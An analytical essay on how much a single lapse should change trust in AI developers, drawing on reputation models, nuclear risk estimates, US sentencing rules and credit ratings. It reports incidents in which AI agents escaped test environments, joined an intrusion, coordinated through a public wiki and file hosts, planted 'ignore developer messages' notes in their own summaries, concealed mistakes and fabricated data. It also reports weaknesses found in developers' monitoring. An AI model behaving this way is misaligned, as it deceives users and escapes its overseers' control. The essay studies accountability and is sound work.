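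The result depends heavily on the 2%, and nobody has measured how often a reliable AI developer breaks a promise that is expensive to keep. If the figure were 5%, one breach would reduce the 80% to 40%. If it were 0.5%, one breach would reduce the 80% to about 6%. If it were zero, the assessor would be certain that the developer was opportunistic, however many tests it had passed, as in Kreps and Wilson's model. Anyone who says that a trustworthy company "would never do that" is in effect choosing zero. Zero is rarely sensible, because even a well-run company employs thousands of people and some of them will misread a rule.

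### Disputed breaches

The calculation so far assumes everyone agrees the developer broke its promise. In practice, an assessor often has only an accusation and a denial. Suppose critics publicly accuse a developer after 80% of its breaches and after 10% of the tests it passed. A reliable developer will then face an accusation after about 11% of its costly tests, and an opportunistic one after about 31%. The likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 2.7, and one accusation lowers the probability that the developer is reliable from 80% to about 60%.

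Companies can build reputations despite this kind of noise. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), a sequel by Fudenberg and Levine, found that a patient company can do about as well as if it could publicly commit to a policy, provided that different policies produce results observers can eventually tell apart.

Keeping the reputation is harder. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, compare companies whose conduct everyone sees with companies whose conduct outsiders see only through noisy signals. When everyone can see, one departure from good conduct reveals the company's type, and fear of this can keep it behaving well indefinitely. When the signals are noisy, observers who are nearly certain that a company is good will attribute one bad signal to chance. The company can then commit a small lapse,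 and later another, with almost no damage to its reputation each time, but over time the lapses reveal its type. Cripps and colleagues conclude that, under noisy signals, a company can't keep up a reputation forever if doing so requires behavior against its own interests.

The developer with the best record has the most freedom to bend its rules, because its critics will find it hardest to persuade anyone. This is a stronger version of the worry that Caplan dismissed. An assessor can partly correct for this problem by recording small disputed lapses, even when each is too weak to change the estimate, and occasionally checking whether a reliable developer would have accumulated so many.

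### When one event refutes the model

Every calculation above assumes that the list of possible explanations is right. Sometimes a single event is good evidence that the list was wrong. Nuclear power provides a well-known example. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). In March 1979 part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

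We can see how far that should have moved an observer by comparing the study's rate with a rival rate of one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, chosen here for illustration. The comparison assumes that US commercial reactors had by then accumulated about 400 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of melts was 400/20,000, or 0.02, and the chance of exactly one was about 2%. At the rival rate, the expected number was 0.4 and the chance of exactly one was about 27%. The accident was therefore nearly 14 times as likely under the rival rate. The 400 reactor-years is a round number, but the ratio would change little with a different total, to about 15 for 300 reactor-years or 12 for 500.

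| Confidence in the study's rate before | Confidence after | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99% | 88% | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 90% | 40% | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 50% | 7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,100 |

After one accident, the observer who was 90% confident in the study should have more than quadrupled the forecast, while the observer who was completely certain of it could learn nothing and would have had to call the accident bad luck. Bad luck would have been a reasonable explanation for a single 2% event if the study had been beyond doubt, but any estimate of a rare disaster depends on assumptions that may be mistaken. An assessor of AI developers should likewise assign some probability to the risk model being wrong, and decide how much before the next incident.

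A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised a related objection to Alexander. A first known event can mean discarding the model, even though going from 1,000 known events to 1,001 changes almost nothing. The commenter also describes a store that estimates its shoplifting losses at $200 a day from what its stock check finds missing. The store then learns of a $500 theft that the check missed. The $500 is a minor loss, but the store no longer knows how much else the check has missed. For the same reason, an AI incident that the developer's own monitoring misses should cast doubt on the developer's earlier incident counts.

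The Hugging Face intrusion refuted at least one simple model, in which agents break out of tests independently at a rate of one in 100,000. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which would be practically impossible under that model. Raising the rate doesn't help much, because the agents recruited one another. The assessor has to replace the assumption of independence with a model in which one escape can lead to hundreds.

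### Why old evidence fades

The type model also assumes that a reliable developer stays reliable. Another of Caplan's readers on Bet On It asked about a coin that had come up heads every day for 15 years and then began coming up tails every time. Nobody would wait another 15 years to stop betting on heads. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a bad meal at a restaurant you have always liked. You could conclude that your earlier meals were unusually good, but you might also suspect that something has changed.

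They describe models in which a firm may be replaced between one period and the next by a new one that customers can't distinguish from the old. The replacement can stand for any hidden change, such as the loss of a key employee or a disruption in supplies. If λ is the probability that nothing has changed, customers should update in two steps:

new belief = λ × (belief after the latest evidence) + (1 − λ) × (starting estimate)

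The second term keeps pulling the belief back toward the starting estimate, so old evidence counts for less each period. If the invented developer with ten kept costly tests has a 10% chance of such a change between one test and the next, the probability that it is reliable reaches only 94% after those ten tests, instead of 99%, and more kept tests would barely raise it. One breach then reduces it to 51%, instead of 89%.

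Evidence of bad conduct also loses weight over time. An estimate of 21% after a breach would drift back to about 59% after ten periods without new evidence, because the developer may well have changed by then.

Outsiders can often see the change happen, and they should then adjust the estimate at that point instead of spreading the adjustment evenly. Suppose the developer with ten kept tests gets a new chief executive, and the assessor thinks there is an even chance that this effectively makes it a new company. The probability that it is reliable should fall from 99% to 90% on the day of the appointment, before anything has gone wrong. A breach soon afterwards would lower it to 36%.

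A change of owner calls for particular care, because customers who still trust the company's name may be relying on the conduct of people who have left. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market in which competent and inept newcomers compete to take over the reputation of a firm leaving the market.

A developer's incentives can change while its owners and managers stay the same. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief scientist cited pressure from competitors. If Anthropic now has more to lose by keeping such a promise, then the sacrifices it made when it had less to lose are weaker evidence of how it will act now.

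Some doubt about whether a company has changed may even help to keep it honest. Mailath and Samuelson show that if a competent firm can never be replaced by a worse one, customers can become so sure of it that new results barely affect their opinion, and the firm then has little reason to keep making an effort. If customers always suspect that the firm may have become worse, it has to keep performing well to reassure them.

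An assessor can also forget breaches too quickly. The survey describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers see only a firm's most recent actions. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its visible record is clean, exploits its customers once, and then starts rebuilding. An assessor who ignored everything more than two years old would give a developer the same opportunity. It is safer to reduce the weight of old breaches gradually, and to reduce it faster only when there is evidence of real change.

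### An accident or a choice?

An assessor should use the rate model if the lapse was an accident that happens at some rate, and the type model if it was a choice somebody made. In the rate model, exposure matters most, and one event usually moves the estimate only a little. In the type model, the size of the change depends mainly on how often a reliable developer would have made the same choice in the same position.

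For Anthropic and Meta, the open network that Irregular supplied was an accident. Neither developer decided to give its models internet access or gained anything from it. xAI, however, chose to release Grok Code Fast 1, which scored above the company's own limit on a test of lying. xAI says the limit didn't cover coding models, so whether the release was a breach is disputed, and the assessor should use a likelihood ratio closer to the one for an accusation than to the one for a proven breach.

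Often nobody outside the company knows whether a failure was an accident or a choice. Suppose that at each costly test, a reliable developer has a 2% chance of choosing to breach, an opportunistic one has a 30% chance, and both have an additional 5% chance of failing by accident. A failure of unknown cause then has a probability of about 7% for a reliable developer and 35% for an opportunistic one. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the probability that the developer is reliable falls from 80% to 44%. If an investigation shows that the failure was a choice, the estimate should fall to 21%. If it was an accident, the estimate should return to 80%, because both types have accidents equally often.

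That gap gives every developer a reason to describe its choices as accidents, so the company's own label is weak evidence. An assessor should look for signs that would be hard to arrange afterwards, such as whether anyone raised the commitment before the decision, whether the company saved money or time by not keeping it, and whether the company acted differently when keeping a similar promise took little money or time.

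Some accidents are partly choices, because a company decides how much to spend on preventing them. A first misconfigured test environment may be bad luck. But if the same fault causes another incident after staff have reported it and had time to fix it, somebody probably decided the repair could wait. The assessor should count that decision in the type model and also add the incident to the rate.

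## Weighing how the developer responded

A developer's response to a lapse is separate evidence and needs its own likelihood ratio. Even if the lapse shows only that somebody left a network open, the response can show whether the company notices its own failures, tells people about them and pays for a proper repair.

In an invented example, half of all developers are candid and half are secretive. When staff find a lapse that nobody outside knows about, a candid developer discloses it within a month 80% of the time, and a secretive one 20% of the time. Once outsiders have published the evidence, nearly all developers of both kinds admit the lapse.

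| What the developer did | Candid developers | Secretive developers | Probability that it is candid, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed within a month, before outsiders knew | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Kept quiet for a month | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Admitted it after outsiders published the evidence | 98% | 90% | 52% |

A developer that stays silent for a month and confesses only after exposure ends up at 21%, so the confession adds one percentage point.

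An assessor should ask who found the lapse, how soon the developer disclosed it, whether the account was complete, whether the developer fixed the cause, and whether the lapse recurred. The answers are not independent, because a company that searches hard for its own lapses will often report them quickly and fully. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of three good answers, each with a ratio of 2, gives 8, but the true combined ratio could be close to 2 if a single policy of openness explains all three.

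### Who found it, and how soon the public heard

It helps to record separately how long a developer took to discover a lapse and how long it then took to disclose it. The first mostly reflects how well the developer monitors its systems, and the second mostly reflects its honesty.

| Case in 2026 | From event to discovery | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | 11 days from the start of the attack | 1 day |
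| OpenAI, posts on a German wiki | About 4 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |

The wiki case is the most damaging to OpenAI's reputation for honesty. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a software developers' site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were exchanging answers to their tasks and ways to escape their test environments. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the posts began on May 24. On June 21, someone on OpenAI's network appears to have browsed the site by hand, and the posts stopped the next day. In the table, that visit counts as the discovery. OpenAI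 acknowledged the episode on September 5, a day after the researchers' report.

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research matter, to be described in research publications, and had put the wiki in that category. This explanation has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm, and that an abandoned wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category. Those reports go to regulators anyway, not to the public. But OpenAI could have told the public without a rule requiring it. Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks and kept the episode hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged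 an investigation.

OpenAI deserves less credit than the table suggests for disclosing its role in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its part secret. Anthropic took six days to disclose its first three incidents but deserves more credit, because the two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. It identified the incidents on July 24, told the affected organizations on July 27 and published on July 30.

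### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosure

On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six cases that outsiders had not reported. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- A model related to Astra wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into 27 of its own summaries, the notes a model keeps for itself during long tasks.
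- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes and inventing missing data.
- A model looked for leaked access keys on GitHub, then made up earnings figures that it could not find.
- Models twice uploaded material to public websites without asking the user.
- Agents used an internal software repository as a message board.
- Agents told to use only local files shared a workbook through public hosting sites.

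Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally be complex and involve third parties, go on a slower track. The Hugging Face and wiki incidents both involved third parties, so the cases outsiders most want to hear about may have no firm publication date. OpenAI says it may publish an early notice in such cases, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

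The deadlines still give an assessor something to record. The relevant date is when an employee first flagged the case, since otherwise a company could meet every deadline by delaying its decision about which track the case belongs on. The framework is also voluntary, as Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose some cases.

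OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing the six cases than for the wiki admission, though less than if it had disclosed them in the spring. It chose to reveal them, but it had promised the framework only after the wiki embarrassed it, and the earliest case dated from October 2025. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI says it observed all six within the previous six months, so staff may have taken several months to notice the earliest one.

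### Whether the account was complete

The faster a developer discloses an incident, the less time it has to investigate fully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search used a quicker method, partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly, and missed the fourth incident. Penalizing Anthropic heavily for the omission would encourage developers to delay disclosure. The company had said in July that its account might change as its understanding did, and it then published a correction that made it look worse.

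Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents in July deserves more suspicion than the facts it reported. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mostly to blame, and listed several ways in which they differed from OpenAI's. By September, Anthropic's further tests indicated that the models were much more to blame than it had suggested. An assessor can usually accept a developer's early dates and counts provisionally, but should give little weight to an early explanation that flatters the company.

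Important facts can also be hard to find in a complete account. Anthropic's August risk report, its periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report, but most of the press led with a change in Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the gap, though a company that wanted its customers to know about it would have put it near the top.

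### Whether the repair worked

Stopping work is a better sign than promising to improve, because the developer gives something up immediately. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of internet access. OpenAI stopped in early July but restarted within days, and its agents were back on the internet a day later.

That recurrence should count for more than a first-time failure, because OpenAI had just tried to close the routes. The agents also communicated through an internal repository, a public wiki and file-hosting sites. When the same behavior turns up in several places, blocking each route doesn't address the cause, and the next lapse will probably come through one that is still open.

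When incidents are rare, it takes many runs without one to show that a repair worked. Anthropic's first search found about one incident per 47,000 runs. By the rule of three, it would take about 141,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below that level. Ten thousand clean runs would be almost no evidence of a repair, because a developer that had changed nothing would have about an 81% chance of the same result. Checking directly that the network is closed would be far quicker, but it would not show whether the models still attack real systems when they can reach them.

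### Counting reports punishes candor

Suppose developer A has ten lapses, finds eight and reports all eight. Developer B has 20, finds four and reports two. Someone who counts only reports would conclude that B is four times as safe, although it has twice as many lapses. The six cases OpenAI disclosed in September could be misread in the same way. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports OpenAI's caution that the cases are examples and do not measure how often misalignment occurs. One of the six was a pattern that appeared in about 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries, so counting it as a single incident would understate how often it happened.

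If outsiders search as well, an assessor can estimate the true total of lapses with a method biologists use to count fish. The assessor multiplies the number the developer reported by the number outsiders found, then divides by the number on both lists. If outsiders find half of each company's lapses, they find five for A, four of which A has reported, so the estimate is 8 × 5 / 4 = 10. They find ten for B, one of which B has reported, so the estimate is 2 × 10 / 1 = 20. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but both sides find conspicuous lapses more easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. B's estimate is also very rough because the overlap is only one lapse. Even a rough estimate, though, would correctly rank B behind A.

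Developers will notice how observers treat them. If outsiders would discover one hidden lapse in five, a company that cares only about its reputation will hide a lapse unless getting caught would hurt it more than five times as much as disclosing it. Courts and regulators can create that gap by setting penalties, but forecasters can't create it by being generous to companies that confess, because they have to follow the evidence.

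### What a confession is worth in American law

The US Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* uses a "culpability score" for organizations convicted of federal crimes. Every organization starts with five points, and the judge adds or subtracts from there.

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Similar misconduct adjudicated less than ten years before the offense | +1 |
| The same, less than five years before | +2 instead |
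| Obstructing the investigation | +3 |
| Having an effective compliance program | −3 |
| Reporting promptly, before discovery was imminent, then cooperating fully and accepting responsibility | −5 |
| Cooperating fully and accepting responsibility, without the early report | −2 |
| Accepting responsibility only | −1 |

A large company can also gain up to five points if senior staff took part in the offense or tolerated it. The score sets two multipliers, which are applied to a base fine for the offense to give the bottom and top of the range. With an invented base fine of $10 million, a score of five gives a range of $10 million to $20 million. A company that reported itself early drops to zero points and a range of $0.5 million to $2 million. One that cooperated only after somebody else had exposed it has three points and faces $6 million to $12 million. A company that had a similar conviction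 three years earlier, and neither reported itself nor cooperated, has seven points and faces $14 million to $28 million.

An early confession takes off more than twice as many points as a recent similar conviction adds. That makes sense for a body trying to encourage reports of offenses it would otherwise never hear about. It would be a poor forecasting rule, because a second similar offense within five years may be better evidence about future offenses than a prompt report is.

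The Justice Department also discounts old misconduct when deciding whether to prosecute. Under guidance from 2022, prosecutors should generally give less weight to criminal cases resolved more than ten years before the current misconduct began, and to civil or regulatory cases resolved more than five years before. Under the Criminal Division's enforcement policy, as revised in May 2025, a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates and repairs the problem will avoid prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances, such as a criminal resolution for similar misconduct in the last five years. A company that cooperates without having disclosed can still get up to 50% off the bottom of the fine range.

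These look-back windows suit companies with decades of history. A ten-year window would cover Anthropic's entire history, which began in 2021. The rules also count only matters that a court or agency has resolved, so the disputed breaches by OpenAI, Google and xAI would not count.

### Why one lie outweighs one blunder

People generally forgive incompetence more easily than dishonesty. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained why in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979). We expect honest people to act honestly nearly all the time and dishonest people to act either way, depending on what benefits them, so we learn a lot about someone from one lie. We learn little from one blunder, because we expect skilled people to do badly sometimes, though we don't expect unskilled people to be able to do brilliantly.

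Likelihood ratios can express the difference, again with invented numbers. If honest people lie about something serious 1% of the time when it would help them, and dishonest people 30% of the time, a lie has a ratio of 30. If competent people fail at a hard task 20% of the time, and incompetent people 60% of the time, a failure has a ratio of 3.

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston tested the idea in *Social Judgment and Social Memory* (1987). They asked students how much various acts revealed about a person, and had them form impressions of people from such acts. Bad acts carried more weight than good ones in judgments of honesty, but good performances carried more weight than bad ones in judgments of intelligence. A general tendency to pay more attention to anything negative would not explain the second result.

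An accused person's response affects judgments of competence and honesty differently. For *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues showed participants a filmed interview with an applicant for an accounting job. A former employer had accused the applicant of filing an incorrect tax return, in some versions because they didn't know the tax rules and in others because they broke them on purpose to please a client. In each case, the applicant either apologized or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust after the accusation of incompetence, and a denial restored more after the accusation of dishonesty. By Reeder and Brewer's reasoning, admitting a mistake does little harm because competent people also make mistakes, but admitting a lie confirms that the person is dishonest.

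A second experiment added evidence about whether the applicant was guilty. Trust recovered better when guilty applicants had apologized and innocent ones had denied the accusation, so denial is risky for the guilty if evidence might come out. Assessors have good reason to distrust their own reactions to a denial, because denying dishonesty works on an audience that can't check, and honest and dishonest companies both have reason to do it. OpenAI's statement that it is "confident" it complies with California's law should therefore barely change the estimate. An explanation of where the missing risk tiers are would be much more informative.

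### Judging a company as if it were a person

The applicant in Kim's experiments was one person, whereas a developer has thousands of employees. David Hamilton and Steven Sherman concluded in *Perceiving Persons and Groups* (1996) that people expect less consistency from a group than from an individual, and so form a less definite impression of its character. That seems right for a large company. If each of 1,000 employees had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of misleading outsiders in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did, even at a company where honesty was the norm.

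The personal model fits better when more senior people made the decision and when it lasted longer. If a press officer gets a date wrong, that is evidence about the press office. If the leadership knew about an incident for weeks and chose to say nothing, as Reuters reported of the wiki, it makes sense to treat the silence much as we would a person's. It would also be useful to know whether anyone inside objected and what happened to them.

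The leniency toward incompetence applies less well to AI developers. It makes sense when judging whether somebody has a skill, because one bad day doesn't disprove it. But a hospital that depends on a model needs its supplier to be careful nearly every time, and patients are no safer if a failure was an honest mistake.

### Who can check the developer's account

Only the developer can see the answers to most of these questions, so outside scrutiny depends on whom it gives access to. The UK test was an exception because AISI ran it, held the transcripts and disclosed the incident on August 4 without needing Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report from AISI.

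For most other matters, Anthropic now relies on METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a six-person METR team the kind of access employees have. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

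So far, more access has not meant more public evidence. METR based its October review of Anthropic's misalignment risk only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The older terms for that review let Anthropic veto or redact anything, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed a much deeper look inside the company and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

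SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR acknowledges the social ties, and also that it works from a research center that hosts some AI company staff.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are the best answer to the charge that METR is too friendly to the company. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning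 threshold. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would probably have published neither. But these reviews don't answer Gyges's point about authority, since Anthropic can still decline to renew the arrangement. If it declined soon after a harsh review, that should greatly change how we judge the company.

Outside testers have also found vulnerabilities in the monitoring that developers rely on to catch lapses. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week tests in 2026. In one, a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. In the other, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found a number of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. When either company reports that it searched for further lapses and found none, its search may have had similar gaps.

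The October review is the closest thing to an outside verdict on Anthropic's safety. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

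METR's agreement with Anthropic gives a customer little reason to raise their estimate of how careful the company is, because a careless developer with the same models would also have posed a low risk in July. The agreement is also weak evidence about later, more capable models.

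## How credit raters treat defaults and infractions

Credit raters have much more practice than AI assessors at deciding how much one failure should count. John Moody began grading American railroad bonds in 1909, and raters have since followed many thousands of borrowers long enough to see which ones repaid their debts.

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay its debts in full and on time. S&P, one of the three largest rating agencies, grades companies and governments from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Grades of BBB- and above are called investment grade, and the rest speculative grade. A single step, such as from AA to AA-, is called a notch. The grades rank borrowers by risk without giving each one a probability, so the natural test is whether the lowest-graded borrowers are the ones that default. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global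 Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) reports that S&P's one-year score for 2024 was 89.4%, on a scale where 0% is no better than chance and 100% is a perfect ranking.

### How S&P counts a company's infractions

S&P Global Ratings starts with a company's business and finances, then adjusts for how well it is run. Under its *Methodology* (2024), analysts mark the company's ownership, board, risk management, reporting and executive team as negative or neutral. Three of the five can also be marked positive. One negative mark makes the overall verdict "moderately negative", which can lower the rating by a notch if it would otherwise have been BBB+ or lower. Two negative marks make the verdict "negative", which lowers the rating by at least one notch, or at least two if it would otherwise have been investment grade.

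Positive marks can't offset a negative one at this stage, so a company with three positives and one negative gets the same verdict as a company with only the negative. Analysts can then move the verdict by one category to account for anything the marks don't reflect, such as a change of leadership that makes the old marks a poor guide, or several recent downgrades that all came from bad governance.

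S&P assesses fines and legal violations under risk management. A single violation isn't normally enough for a negative mark. S&P looks for a history of infractions "beyond isolated episodes, or outside industry norms", with significant fines and too little time since then to build a better record. The comparison with industry norms serves the same purpose as the allowance for Irregular's faulty test environments. S&P doesn't specify how many infractions are too many to count as isolated, so two analysts could reasonably disagree.

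A company that has had control failures or large fines can return to a neutral score if there is "clear evidence" that it has fixed the problems. For a positive score, it should also have had no notable fines, typically for two years. A record of slow or ineffective responses, including to severe cyberattacks, is itself a negative. By that standard, OpenAI's failed fix in July would matter more than the late-May sighting.

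S&P gives a company a neutral mark when there isn't enough evidence for a positive or negative one. But if the evidence is missing because the company failed to supply something it "should reasonably be able and willing to provide", the analyst may mark it down. An assessor could treat the "unknown" rows in a ledger of commitments the same way. If a developer doesn't say how it guards its model weights, that row should stay unknown, but a developer has much less reason to withhold a risk tier that its own framework tells it to assign. OpenAI's missing tiers could therefore count somewhat against it.

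A single governance failure may barely move a credit rating, as the case of AI chipmaker Nvidia shows. On November 25, 2026, S&P warned that it would probably downgrade the company from AA, two notches below the top rating, citing increased governance risk after chief executive Jensen Huang left and then returned. CNA's *S&P warns Nvidia's board may be compromised* (2026) reports that S&P could act within 90 days but expected to lower the rating by only one notch, unless investigations or new disclosures hurt the company's reputation or prospects. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 7%, putting it on course to lose over $250 billion in market value, according to trend.at's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). The two reactions are compatible because shareholders lose money whenever a company's prospects get worse, while lenders lose money only if it can't pay its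 debts, and Nvidia probably could even if it were badly governed.

### Companies that default twice

Companies that have already defaulted are much more likely than others to default. S&P Global Ratings' *Credit FAQ* (2024) followed companies that had defaulted at least once and since received a new rating. Over the 12 months to December 2023, 15.1% of them defaulted again, compared with 3.7% of all speculative-grade companies. S&P also found that the time between defaults gets shorter with each one.

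Most of these companies were rated B- or lower when they emerged from default, while the 3.7% covers stronger companies too, so the difference doesn't show that a default quadruples the risk of another. A better comparison would be with companies that had the same rating and had never defaulted. If the gap disappeared, the old default would give a lender no information beyond what the new rating already included.

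S&P also publishes the share of each year's defaults that come from repeat defaulters, which was 35% in 2023. This share differs from the chance that a past defaulter will default again, because it also depends on how many past defaulters there are. For 2026, S&P Global Ratings (2026) put the share at 31% through September 30, and a month later S&P Global Ratings (2026) put it at 44%, although only seven companies had defaulted in October. S&P Global Ratings (2026) had counted 91 defaults for the year by early November, three of them in the previous week. Subtracting those three and October's seven leaves about 81 before October, of which about 25 were repeats at the 31% share. Even if all seven October defaulters had defaulted before, the share would have risen only to 32 in 88, or 36%. S&P must have changed its definition, reclassified earlier defaults or made a mistake, and neither figure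 is safe to use until it explains which.

Lenders also tend to lose more when a company defaults again. S&P looked at 80 American companies with 157 defaults between them. Holders of term loans, which are among the first debts to be repaid, recovered an average of 71% after a first default and 64% after later ones. For holders of senior unsecured bonds, the averages were 63% and 37.6%. S&P suggests that the first restructuring may not have fixed what was wrong with the business.

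Many of these first defaults were distressed exchanges rather than missed payments. In a distressed exchange, a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept new terms, such as a later repayment date or a smaller sum. David Hamilton of Moody's Analytics studied 1,173 borrowers going back to 1979. Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026) reports that more than one in three distressed restructurings ended in another restructuring or a "hard" default, meaning a bankruptcy or a missed payment. About a quarter ended in a hard default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Distressed-Debt Deals Often End in ‘Hard Default,’ Moody’s Warns* (2026).

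Hamilton also found that more than 70% of those hard defaults came within two years. Out of 100 companies that restructure, about 25 will eventually have a hard default, about 18 of them in the first two years. Of the 82 that get through those two years, about seven will have one later, so the risk for a company that gets that far is about 9%, down from 25% at the start. Nobody has enough cases to know whether lapses by AI developers follow a similar pattern, but if they do, the months after a lapse are the time to watch most closely, and a clean year then should count for more than a clean year later.

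### When a changed promise counts as a default

Lenders have had to decide whether a renegotiated promise is a broken one, and Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause raises the same problem. Moody's data imply that the default rate for private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) is 1.6% without distressed exchanges, in which struggling borrowers renegotiate their debt, and 4.7% with them.

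S&P counts a debt exchange as a default if the borrower is in distress and the new terms give investors materially less than the original promise. Refinancing at a lower rate is therefore not a default for a healthy company, but an exchange counts if the company sought easier terms because it probably couldn't meet the old ones. By this definition, 59.3% of the 145 corporate defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges.

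Anthropic's revision easily meets the second condition, because people who relied on the promise to pause got materially less when the company dropped it. The equivalent of distress would be that Anthropic was unlikely to keep the promise if it had stayed in force. Its chief scientist's remark about competitors suggests this was the case, so S&P's test would probably put the revision close to a default. A company also usually has to ask bondholders to accept an exchange, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy without the agreement of anyone who relied on it.

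Lenders can also lose sight of old defaults because of how they are recorded. In its standard default statistics, S&P Global Ratings treats a company that re-emerges from default as a new entity. This is reasonable for measuring how well ratings work, since the company gets a new rating. But an assessor who treated an AI developer as new after it reorganized or renamed its safety team would leave out the most important part of its history.

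### Why one late payment costs a good borrower more

Most American lenders judge consumers with a score from FICO, which uses a person's credit file to estimate how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. Scores run from 300 to 850, and higher is better. In 2011 FICO published estimates of how a late mortgage payment would affect borrowers with different starting scores.

| | Borrower starting at 680 | Borrower starting at 780 |
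|---|---|---|
| Score after paying 30 days late | 600–620 | 670–690 |
| Points lost | 60–80 | 90–110 |
| Time to recover fully | About 9 months | About 3 years |
| Score after paying 90 days late | 600–620 | 650–670 |
| Time to recover fully | About 9 months | About 7 years |

The recovery times assume the borrower pays everything else on time. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to remove most late payments from a person's file after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten.

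The borrower with the better record loses more points for one late payment and takes much longer to regain them. Lenders expected almost no late payments from that borrower, so they learn a lot from one, whereas the other borrower's score of 680 already reflected some risk of trouble. The figures therefore contradict Caplan's advice to forgive one bad act by an old friend only at first sight.

The pooling formula for developers gives the same asymmetry. With the invented group average of 0.2 lapses per release, a lapse after twenty clean releases raises a developer's estimate from 0.067 to 0.097, an increase of 45%. For a developer with four lapses in five releases, another lapse raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.44, an increase of 9%. In lapses per release, however, the two increases are nearly equal, at 0.03 and 0.04. Designers of credit scores usually make a fixed number of points represent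 a fixed multiple of the odds, so the points follow the proportional change and exaggerate the fall of anyone who started near the top.

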